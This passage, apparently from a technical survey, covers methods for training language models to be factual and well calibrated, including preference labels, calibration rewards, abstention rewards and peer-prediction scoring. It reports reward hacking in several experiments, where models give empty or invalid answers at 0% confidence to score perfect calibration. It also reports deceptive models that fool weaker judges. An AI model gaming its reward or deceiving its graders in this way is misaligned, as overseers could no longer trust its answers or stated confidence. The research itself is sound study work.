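*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced two ways to rank long answers by factual accuracy without human labelers. One scores each claim against reference texts, and the other uses the model's confidence in the claim as a stand-in for truth. Both methods average these scores and label the answer with the higher average as preferred. *FLAME* (2024) found that DPO on answer pairs ranked by factuality made answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

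Results for long texts were less clear. In one *FLAME* comparison, biographies from a model without DPO averaged 19.9 correct facts and 19.5 errors. Those from a version that also went through DPO averaged 25.5 correct facts and 36.8 errors, so a smaller share of the information was true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) limits length differences when it builds its preference pairs. It samples ten answers per prompt, scores them with an automatic fact checker, and, among pairs whose lengths differ by no more than about 10%, picks the one with the largest gap in the share of correct claims. This produced 3,700 pairs.

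Two papers from 2026 deal with flawed labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* uses a yes-or-no factuality label for each answer in ordinary preference data to correct pairs in which preference and truth conflict. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* combines several automatic measures, none reliable alone, to decide which of two summaries better fits its source.

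All of these labels reward truer content, but they don't directly reward a model for expressing doubt when it is unsure. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used preference pairs that do. A speaker model wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model saw each reply with the answer blanked out and judged from the remaining wording whether to accept it. Correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for first, followed by correct answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted. This ranking produced about 14,000 pairs for DPO.

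As a control, they also trained models on pairs labeled only by whether the answer was correct. The next table averages results across three base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Confidence here means the listener's probability of accepting the answer.

| Training | AUROC | ECE | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.20 | 9% |
| Pairs labeled by correctness | 0.62 | 0.20 | 10% |
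| Pairs labeled by correctness and listener (LACIE) | 0.75 | 0.13 | 31% |

Correctness labels alone slightly improved the separation of right and wrong answers but left the average ECE unchanged. In the chat versions of the same models, correctness labels lowered the average ECE from 0.22 to 0.16, while LACIE lowered it to 0.12. On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers from the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 27% to 39% with correctness labels and to 55% with LACIE, though LACIE's answers were less informative. The models also learned to say "I don't know" much more often, although the training data contained no abstentions.

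Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then had five annotators judge the models' answers to trivia questions, and left out of the analysis any questions the annotators could answer themselves. The annotators accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model but only 17 from the LACIE-trained model, a drop of 47%. The number of correct answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The test was small and covered only one model and one kind of question.

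### Pairs ranked by the model's own confidence

Correctness labels need an answer key. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) tests RLSF, a method that, like peer prediction, does not use one. RLSF samples ten solutions to a question and ranks them by how far the probability of each answer token exceeds that of the next most likely token. The model then trains on these rankings, either directly with DPO or through a reward model with PPO. The next table gives ECE, measured on token probabilities.

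| Model and question set | Before RLSF | RLSF with DPO | RLSF with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, MultiArith (arithmetic) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy (science) | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The DPO version made ECE worse in five of the six cases, as one would expect from labels that always favor the more confident solution regardless of whether it is right. The PPO version improved ECE in four cases and made it slightly worse in two, while accuracy rose in five. In one example, the model gave the same wrong answer before and after training, but its probability for that answer fell from 0.99 to 0.71. It isn't clear why PPO lowered confidence when the same rankings raised ECE under DPO, and van Niekerk and colleagues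 don't isolate the cause.

For comparison, they also trained the two math models with URM, a strong public reward model that learned from ordinary preference data. ECE rose and accuracy fell in all four tests. For Qwen on GSM8K, ECE went from 0.43 to 0.51. The self-ranked PPO runs did better on both measures in all four tests, so labels that reflect neither human preferences nor correctness can do less harm than a reward model trained on preferences.

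### Format or source of the label?

LACIE and its control used the same format, questions and training method, and differed only in the rule for choosing the winner. CDPO and ordinary DPO on the same answers are a similar comparison, although CDPO also added new pairs. In both experiments, calibration improved most when the labels linked expressed confidence to answer quality. A good part of the overconfidence in preference-trained models therefore comes from what the labels reward, and developers can reduce it without giving up pairwise comparisons.

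The format still limits what a model can learn. Suppose a LACIE speaker is right with probability p and can sound either confident enough to be accepted or doubtful enough to be rejected. If a confident reply and a doubtful one give the same answer, the confident one wins whenever that answer is right and loses otherwise, so it wins more often than it loses when p is above 50%. If the replies give different answers that are independently right or wrong, the confident one wins only when both are right (probability p²), loses whenever it is wrong (probability 1 − p), and otherwise ties. It then wins more often than it loses only when p is above about 62%.

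Either threshold may suit a trivia game, but both are far too low for the drug dose, which required 91%. Developers could raise the threshold by giving more weight to pairs that contain an accepted error, but the information about how much errors matter would then come from the weights, not the comparisons.

One advantage of LACIE over the reward that scores a written probability is that it trains the tone and detail of the whole reply. This advantage comes from the listener and doesn't depend on pairs. The listener produces a probability of acceptance, which LACIE reduces to a yes or no at a 66% cutoff before ranking the replies. Developers already have the answer key, so they could instead apply the Brier score to the listener's probability, which would keep the difference between a reply that sounds 70% sure and one that sounds certain.

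## Experiments with correctness and calibration rewards

In theory, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else trains a model never to abstain and lets its stated confidence change freely. In experiments, models trained this way stop abstaining, and their stated confidence usually rises. Adding a calibration term to the reward corrects most of this on questions like those in training, but less on other questions. Researchers disagree about whether the term reduces accuracy.

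### Confidence under a correctness-only reward

Damani and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned, and trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. With a correctness-only reward, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. ECE fell only because accuracy rose, since average stated confidence, estimated as before from accuracy and ECE, also rose, from about 93% to 100%.

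On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed (53.3% before training, 53.9% after), so it didn't offset the rise in confidence. ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, and AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is chance level. ECE changed less in two other models on the same six sets, staying at 0.48 for OLMo 2 and rising from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. The prompts used to elicit confidence also differed before and after training, which may explain part of the rise in the first model.

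Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math problems and saw its average confidence climb from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also measured overconfidence with a variant of ECE that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. It rose from 0.312 to 0.362. These two values match their results for token probabilities, while the confidence that the model writes changed differently:

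| Qwen3-8B, average of five math tests | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

The model's written confidence numbers became less overconfident, mainly because accuracy rose. But AUROC fell on both confidence measures, so confidence predicted less well which answers were right.

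The size of the rise in token probability is uncertain. Under the published formula, overconfidence can't exceed ECE because it sums only some of the same gaps, yet the reported overconfidence is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. Ma and colleagues may have averaged over the overconfident answers alone. ECE also can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. They tracked this training run on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where an average confidence of 0.98 and an accuracy of 42.5% would make ECE at least 0.55, but they report 0.370. The 0.98 must therefore come from a different measure or set of responses.

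They explain the rise with a proof that the reward is highest when a model puts all its probability on one correct response. But a model that spreads its probability over many correct responses gets the same reward, as they acknowledge in their appendix. Maximizing the reward therefore doesn't require this narrowing.

### Questions without an answer

Answer checking normally uses questions that have answers, so a model gets no practice at recognizing those that don't, such as a word problem with a missing number. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. The reasoning models were more accurate in math and science but worse at abstaining. Giving one of them, s1.1, more room to reason raised its accuracy further but made it abstain on fewer of the unanswerable questions. A prompt describing when not to answer helped both kinds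 of model.

Both reasoning models had learned mainly by imitating other models' worked solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Another result in the paper, however, points to the answer-checking stage. Song, Shi and Zhao also found weaker abstention after reinforcement learning, which they called a "hallucination tax". According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models often represent internally that a problem has no solution but answer anyway.

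*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven newer models and found the same weakness. The models tended to handle unanswerable questions worse than answerable ones, and they reasoned about the unanswerable ones for at least as long. Comparisons with instruction-tuned versions again pointed to the reasoning training as the cause.

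Instructions alone do little to restore abstention. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a right one and earn 0 for "I don't know". On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. The models abstained more on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no stated penalty to 21% at the highest one.

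### Adding the Brier score

Damani and colleagues' method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, gives an answer, writes about what might be wrong with it, and then states the probability that the answer is correct. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score of that probability.

The training set was 20,000 HotpotQA questions, altered to vary how sure the model could reasonably be. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third kept both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third kept one, and a third kept neither.

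The experiments compared RLCR with the correctness-only model and with several ways of adding confidence estimates to that model's answers afterward. One method trained a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether each answer was right. Another used the average probability of the answer's tokens.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Six other sets: ECE | Six other sets: AUROC |
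|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness only, with token probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error and lost less than one point of accuracy. The second model did almost as well there, but using it requires running two large models. Token probability gave the best ranking of the answers but was far too high, because the model had usually already reached its answer while reasoning.

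Calibration transferred only partly to the other six sets. An ECE of 0.21 is about half the untrained model's, but answers given with 80% confidence could still be right only 59% of the time. The researchers also sampled several replies to each question and added up the confidence given to different answers, only one of which could be right. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on other sets.

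The written analysis contributed less than the reward did. When the correctness-only model also wrote one, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. RLCR also improved calibration in the two other models. Compared with correctness-only training, it cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo 2 but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B.

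For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. Accuracy on three math tests was nearly the same with the correctness-only reward (72.9%) and RLCR (72.7%), but ECE was lower with RLCR (0.10 versus 0.26). The model's analyses were generic and seldom referred to particular steps in a solution, so the researchers tried a warm-up before RLCR, fine-tuning the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. On the math tests, this lowered ECE to 0.08 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on other subjects dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

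Most of that loss came from a formatting error. The warmed-up model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one sentence to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

### Training confidence alone

The loophole in a reward for calibration alone also appears in practice. When Damani and colleagues trained the correctness-only model further on just the Brier score, its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which resulted in a perfect ECE of 0.

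They also tested the logarithmic score in the combined reward, which has the same loophole when the best answer is less than about 65% likely to be right. On an artificial task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence almost every time. It didn't do this on HotpotQA, even though many answers fell below the threshold. Accuracy there was 59.5% and ECE was 0.07, both slightly worse than with the Brier score. A model may never discover the loophole if it rarely produces invalid answers at 0% confidence.

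*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by training only the model's stated confidence, not its answer. The model first answers the question, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Because a false answer can no longer raise the reward, the logarithmic score is safe to use. The researchers cap the probabilities just short of 0 and 1 so that the penalty stays finite.

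They trained Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and tested it on multiple-choice questions from two other fields without further training:

| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

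Accuracy on TriviaQA was 63.1% both before and after training. Confidence became more informative on all three datasets, but ECE didn't improve on CommonsenseQA. A small classifier that read the model's internal activations did slightly better on TriviaQA, with an ECE of 0.019, but much worse on MedQA (0.210) and CommonsenseQA (0.482). RLCR also transferred better than a separate classifier, so training the model itself to judge its answers may have a real advantage. Bani-Harouni and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA training on four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, which ended with ECEs between 0.03 and 0.15.

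The same comparison included PPO-M and PPO-C, the two remedies for reward models that favor high confidence. On TriviaQA their ECE was 0.33 and 0.36, about the same as without calibration training. This is unsurprising because their rewards aren't proper scores.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

RLCR gives the whole response one reward, so an error in the confidence number also affects the training of the reasoning and the answer. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes a loss of accuracy likely, and in their experiments RLCR did lose several points. Two other groups found almost no loss:

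| Experiment | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, three math tests | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, Qwen3.5-4B, hard math problems | 88.5% | 88.7% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, five math tests | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, five math tests | 64.3% | 59.8% |
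| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, three coding tests | 51.4% | 48.2% |

Part of RLCR's accuracy loss on the Qwen3-8B math tests comes from the prompt. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it only had to solve the problem and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence, as the RLCR model always did. RLCR scored less than one point below the 57.4% figure. It was ahead on three of the five tests and behind on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have only 30 problems each. Its seven-point deficit on the 2024 exam is about two problems.

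Ma and colleagues propose an alternative, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), which trains the reasoning and answer on correctness alone and applies a calibration reward only to the confidence number. On the same five math tests, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy and reduced ECE from 0.435 before training to 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR. When both models stated their confidence, DCPO was only slightly better calibrated than RLCR but 4.3 points more accurate.

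### How both theorems can hold

Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR's reward is highest when a model gives the answer most likely to be correct and states calibrated confidence in it. Ma and colleagues prove that in an overconfident model, a step toward accuracy conflicts with a step toward calibration. These results don't contradict each other, because the first describes the best possible model and the second describes a moment during training. A model can lose accuracy while training toward that optimum, and the loss remains if training stops early.

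Suppose half of a model's responses to a question are right and state 90% confidence, while the other half are wrong and state 70%. Its average confidence is 80% and its accuracy 50%. Making the less confident responses more common would lower the average confidence, but those are the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues measure the conflict with an inner product, which is negative when two steps point in broadly opposite directions:

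inner product = −(slope of the calibration loss) × Cov(correctness, confidence).

The slope is positive when average confidence exceeds accuracy, and the covariance is positive when correct responses tend to have higher confidence. When both conditions hold, the product is negative. For a smooth score such as the Brier score, the slope is zero when confidence equals accuracy, so the conflict disappears at the point the other theorem describes.

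Some steps can still improve both when the product is negative. In the example, the model could keep all its answers and write lower numbers after them.

A more serious limitation of the proof is that it treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. If training moves 10 points of probability from the right responses to the wrong ones, average confidence falls from 80% to 78%, but accuracy falls from 50% to 40%. The gap grows from 30 to 38 points, so this step makes calibration worse. In general, shifting probability from wrong responses to right ones raises accuracy at least as much as it raises average confidence, since stated confidence must lie between 0% and 100%. If the calibration loss accounts for the change in accuracy, the conflict disappears.

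RLCR's reward compares each response's confidence with whether that response was right, and doesn't use average accuracy. In the example, the Brier penalty is 0.01 for the right responses and 0.49 for the wrong ones, so the calibration term also favors the right ones. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why RLCR lost accuracy.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, and seven state 10% confidence while one states 20%. A correctness-only reward gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing from the group. RLCR gives the seven −0.01 and the other −0.04. After the division, the last response gets a weight of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each, compared with about −0.026 and +0.004 without it. Training then discourages everything in the last response, including its reasoning, and encourages the other seven, even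 though they are also wrong.

This fits the pattern in the results. Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation, and Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that also omits it. Ma and colleagues include it in DCPO, where the separate rewards keep the confidence number from affecting the reasoning. If they also trained RLCR with the division, that could explain much of the accuracy RLCR lost. The experiments also differed in their models, data and group sizes (8 responses against 32 for Damani's group), so only a test of RLCR with and without the division on the same problems would show whether the division was responsible.

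DCPO's own calibration reward penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target, so it isn't a proper score. The target is halfway between the response's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the group that was right. If six of eight responses are right, the target is 87.5% for a right response and 37.5% for a wrong one. A model that can't distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones should give each a confidence of 75%, for an average penalty of 0.1875, but a confidence of 87.5% lowers the average penalty to 0.125.

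Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to honest average confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper score. When they used the group's accuracy alone as the target, which would reward 75% in this example, average ECE was worse, at 0.209. That version was the best calibrated on the easiest test but did poorly on the hardest, so its confidence may not carry over well to harder problems.

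Separate rewards did not help in every experiment. Damani and colleagues tried training only the analysis and the confidence number, starting from the finished correctness-only model. Accuracy on HotpotQA was about the same as RLCR's, at 62.0%, but calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.08 compared with 0.03 for RLCR. They suggest that the finished model may have been a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other. DCPO trains both parts together, so its results aren't directly comparable with these.

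### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

Developers who need a decision more than a probability can reward abstention directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model is more than 50% sure. Suppose again that eight replies to a hard question include one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions. GRPO gave each abstention a weight of −0.38 with the correctness-only reward, but gives it +0.54 with the three-way reward.

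They trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and, for comparison, with a right-or-wrong reward that treats an abstention as an error. The next table shows results averaged over four sets of factual questions.

| Source of facts and training reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Memory only: right or wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
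| Memory only: three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Retrieved documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Retrieved documents: right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Retrieved documents: three-way | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Compared with it, the three-way reward lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 8 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 to 43 points. The model still answered too many of the hardest questions, which require combining several facts. Working from memory, it got 8.2% of them right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored better by never answering them.

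Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty for a wrong answer in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and hardly ever abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones.

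At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 steps, then gradually resumed answering them and abstained on only 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything and never recovered. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every reply is an abstention, so a model can get stuck abstaining even if it could answer some questions with near certainty.

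They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty on hard competition math problems. For comparison, they trained one RLCR model and counted an answer as an abstention if its stated confidence was below the threshold that the penalty implies.

| Penalty (threshold) | Trained to abstain: right | Trained to abstain: wrong | Trained to abstain: abstained | RLCR with threshold: right | RLCR with threshold: wrong | RLCR with threshold: abstained |
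|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 (50%) | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 (67%) | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| 5 (83%) | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% |
| 10 (91%) | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |

The last row uses the threshold required for the drug dose. Both approaches cut wrong answers to under 3%, but the model trained for that penalty gave right answers about 20 percentage points more often. The RLCR results hardly change between thresholds of 67% and 83%, which shows that the model almost never stated a confidence in that range and that its confidence scores were too coarse for strict thresholds.

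Compared with the model trained at a penalty of 5, the model trained at a penalty of 10 gave 19 points fewer right answers and 2.5 points fewer wrong ones. About 88% of the answers given up would therefore have been right, slightly below the 91% threshold for answering, so the added caution made sense on average. It could still be excessive on individual problems. In one logic puzzle that the penalty-free model solved every time, the model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on 72% of its attempts.

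RLCR has the advantage that a single model can serve users with any threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to get the same flexibility by training one model with varying penalties and stating the penalty in each prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. It behaved almost like a model trained on the average penalty.

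### Answers with several claims

Most of these experiments use questions with one short answer, while a biography or a medical explanation contains many claims. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested lists of answers using QAMPARI, whose questions each have several correct answers, and had the model state a confidence for each item. Training reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.08. A model trained only on single trivia answers reached 0.18 on the same task, so part of the skill carried over. But a list is easier than ordinary prose to divide into claims and check against a key.

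In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues trained a model to write paragraphs that include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance". A second model, standing in for the reader, uses each paragraph to assign probabilities to answers to related questions. A proper scoring rule scores these forecasts, and the score determines the first model's reward. Llama 2 7B trained this way was better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

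The method resembles LACIE, but it scores the reader's probabilities directly instead of reducing them to acceptance or rejection. It still needs questions with known answers, and it doesn't penalize the writer for false claims that are irrelevant to those questions.

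## Scoring answers that nobody can check

A reward for correctness and the Brier score both need an answer key. Many questions, such as whether a research plan is sound, don't have one, and the answers to others become known years too late to use in training. Economists faced the same problem when they wanted to pay people for honest opinions that nobody could verify. They solved it by scoring each person's report against other people's. Paying for agreement alone doesn't work, because it rewards people for saying whatever they expect the others to say.

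### Using one report to predict another

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004; journal version 2005) introduced peer prediction for people who rate products. Each rater reports only what they experienced. A central system turns that report into a forecast of another rater's report, then scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

In their example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of users a good experience, and a low-quality one 45%. A user who has a bad experience should still think the next user has a 54% chance of a good one. If she earned points for matching the next user's report, she would therefore report a good experience. Peer prediction instead converts her report into a forecast of the chance that the next user has a good experience, which is 54% if she reports "bad" and 71% if she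 reports "good". She believes the chance is 54%, so under the logarithmic score she expects to earn −0.69 from the honest report and −0.75 from the false one.

The system has to know how common each kind of product is and how often each one satisfies its users, and the raters have to agree with those figures. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying as long as everyone else is honest. But it isn't the only equilibrium. If all raters in this example report "good" whatever their experience, each earns ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest raters average −0.63. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that raters could collude. They suggest making the payments among raters add up to zero, so that the raters can't all gain. They also suggest waiting until the reports are in and then choosing at random whose report each rater has to predict.

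### Rewarding the surprisingly common answer

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in *Science* in 2004, doesn't require the system to know the background probabilities. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score has two parts. The information score is

ln(actual share giving this answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. It is positive when an answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero for an exact prediction and negative otherwise.

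Suppose 100 people say whether a drug dose is safe. Sixty say it is, and they predict that 90% of people will agree. Forty say it is dangerous but predict that 75% will call it safe.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 84% | −0.33 | −0.31 | −0.64 |
| Dangerous | 40% | 14% | +1.02 | −0.05 | +0.97 |

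"Dangerous" gets the higher score although most people said "safe".

People who falsely claim danger can still expect to score worse than if they answered honestly. The predictions above are consistent with 84% of such doses being harmless and 16% being risky, with about 94% of people calling the harmless ones safe and 60% calling the risky ones safe. Under those rates, someone who believes the dose is safe sees only an 11% chance that it is risky. They can expect an information score of about 0.01 for answering honestly and −0.35 for claiming danger.

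The guarantee depends on having many respondents who share the same background beliefs, treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and don't coordinate. Even then, a group in which everyone reports the opposite of their belief can score as well as an honest group.

The method has worked on people. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, participants said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized from a list in which a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying participants by their scores made their answers more truthful. A related method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, without paying anyone. MIT News reported in 2017 that it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote.

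### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to free-form answers from language models. Several participant models answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant was to write its exact answer, first without help and then after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is

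ln P(first answer | second answer) − ln P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the expert's probability for the first from 10% to 30%, the second participant scores ln 3, or about 1.10. The expert also sees both participants' answers to a few earlier questions, so it can learn how their answers are related. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps predict a poorly informed one, since someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make.

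The first theorem extends a known result. If all the models share the same background beliefs, honest answers and honest expert probabilities form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. In the honest equilibrium, a participant's expected score depends on how much information its answer carries about the others' answers, and distorting answers can't increase that information. A group that always gives the same answer scores zero, because the expert can predict the answer without help.

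A second theorem doesn't require shared beliefs if the pools of participants and experts are large and diverse enough. If the theorem's two limits on how far probabilities can vary add up to 1 on the logarithmic scale, its formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts to keep the possible gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability on four-option questions. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires roughly 800,000 of each. Smaller pools may still work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

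The training experiment used four copies of Llama 3.1 8B as participants, one instructed to deceive, and a single expert with 135 million parameters. The 37,079 questions covered 85 domains, from mathematics to law. Qiu and colleagues used the known answers only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned the model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, and training with DPO on 120,000 pairs recovered most of the lost accuracy.

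Neither theorem covers that last step. Both assume that each participant receives its score as a payoff, but the pairs discard the margins between scores, which can stop even a proper score from rewarding honesty. The experiment is therefore evidence that the pairs work in this setting, but it doesn't test the proof. The same training hardly changed an ordinary Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive, so the experiment shows only that the training can repair a model that had been taught to.

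### Weak experts and weak judges

The usual alternative to peer prediction is for a model to read each answer and grade it from 1 to 10. In the training experiment, peer prediction with the 135-million-parameter expert beat grading by a 7-billion-parameter judge. In separate tests of whether scores reveal deception, judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

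Qiu and colleagues found that detection generally improved as the expert became weaker relative to the participants. They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror learns little from a witness because they can work out the answer alone. A weak juror depends on the witness, so a misleading witness does more damage and gets a much lower score.

The pattern isn't uniform, though. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model higher than the deceptive copy on 80% of questions, compared with 54% when the participants were copies of the expert itself. But a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on only 44% of questions when judging a Qwen model more than twice its size, while a 7-billion-parameter expert did so on 74% when judging copies of itself.

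A model instructed to deceive is also easier to detect than one that makes an honest mistake. The next table shows how well the scores correlated with whether answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
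| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome are usually low, so Qiu and colleagues also compared average scores with average accuracy by subject. The correlation between these averages was 0.80 in mathematics, where answers are comparatively easy to check anyway, and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

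### A truth serum against sycophancy

The Bayesian truth serum can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) give a model prompts that each contain a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it, and sample 64 replies to each prompt. Each reply answers the question and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The replies are scored as if they came from 64 respondents, and GRPO uses the scores as rewards, so no one has to supply correct answers.

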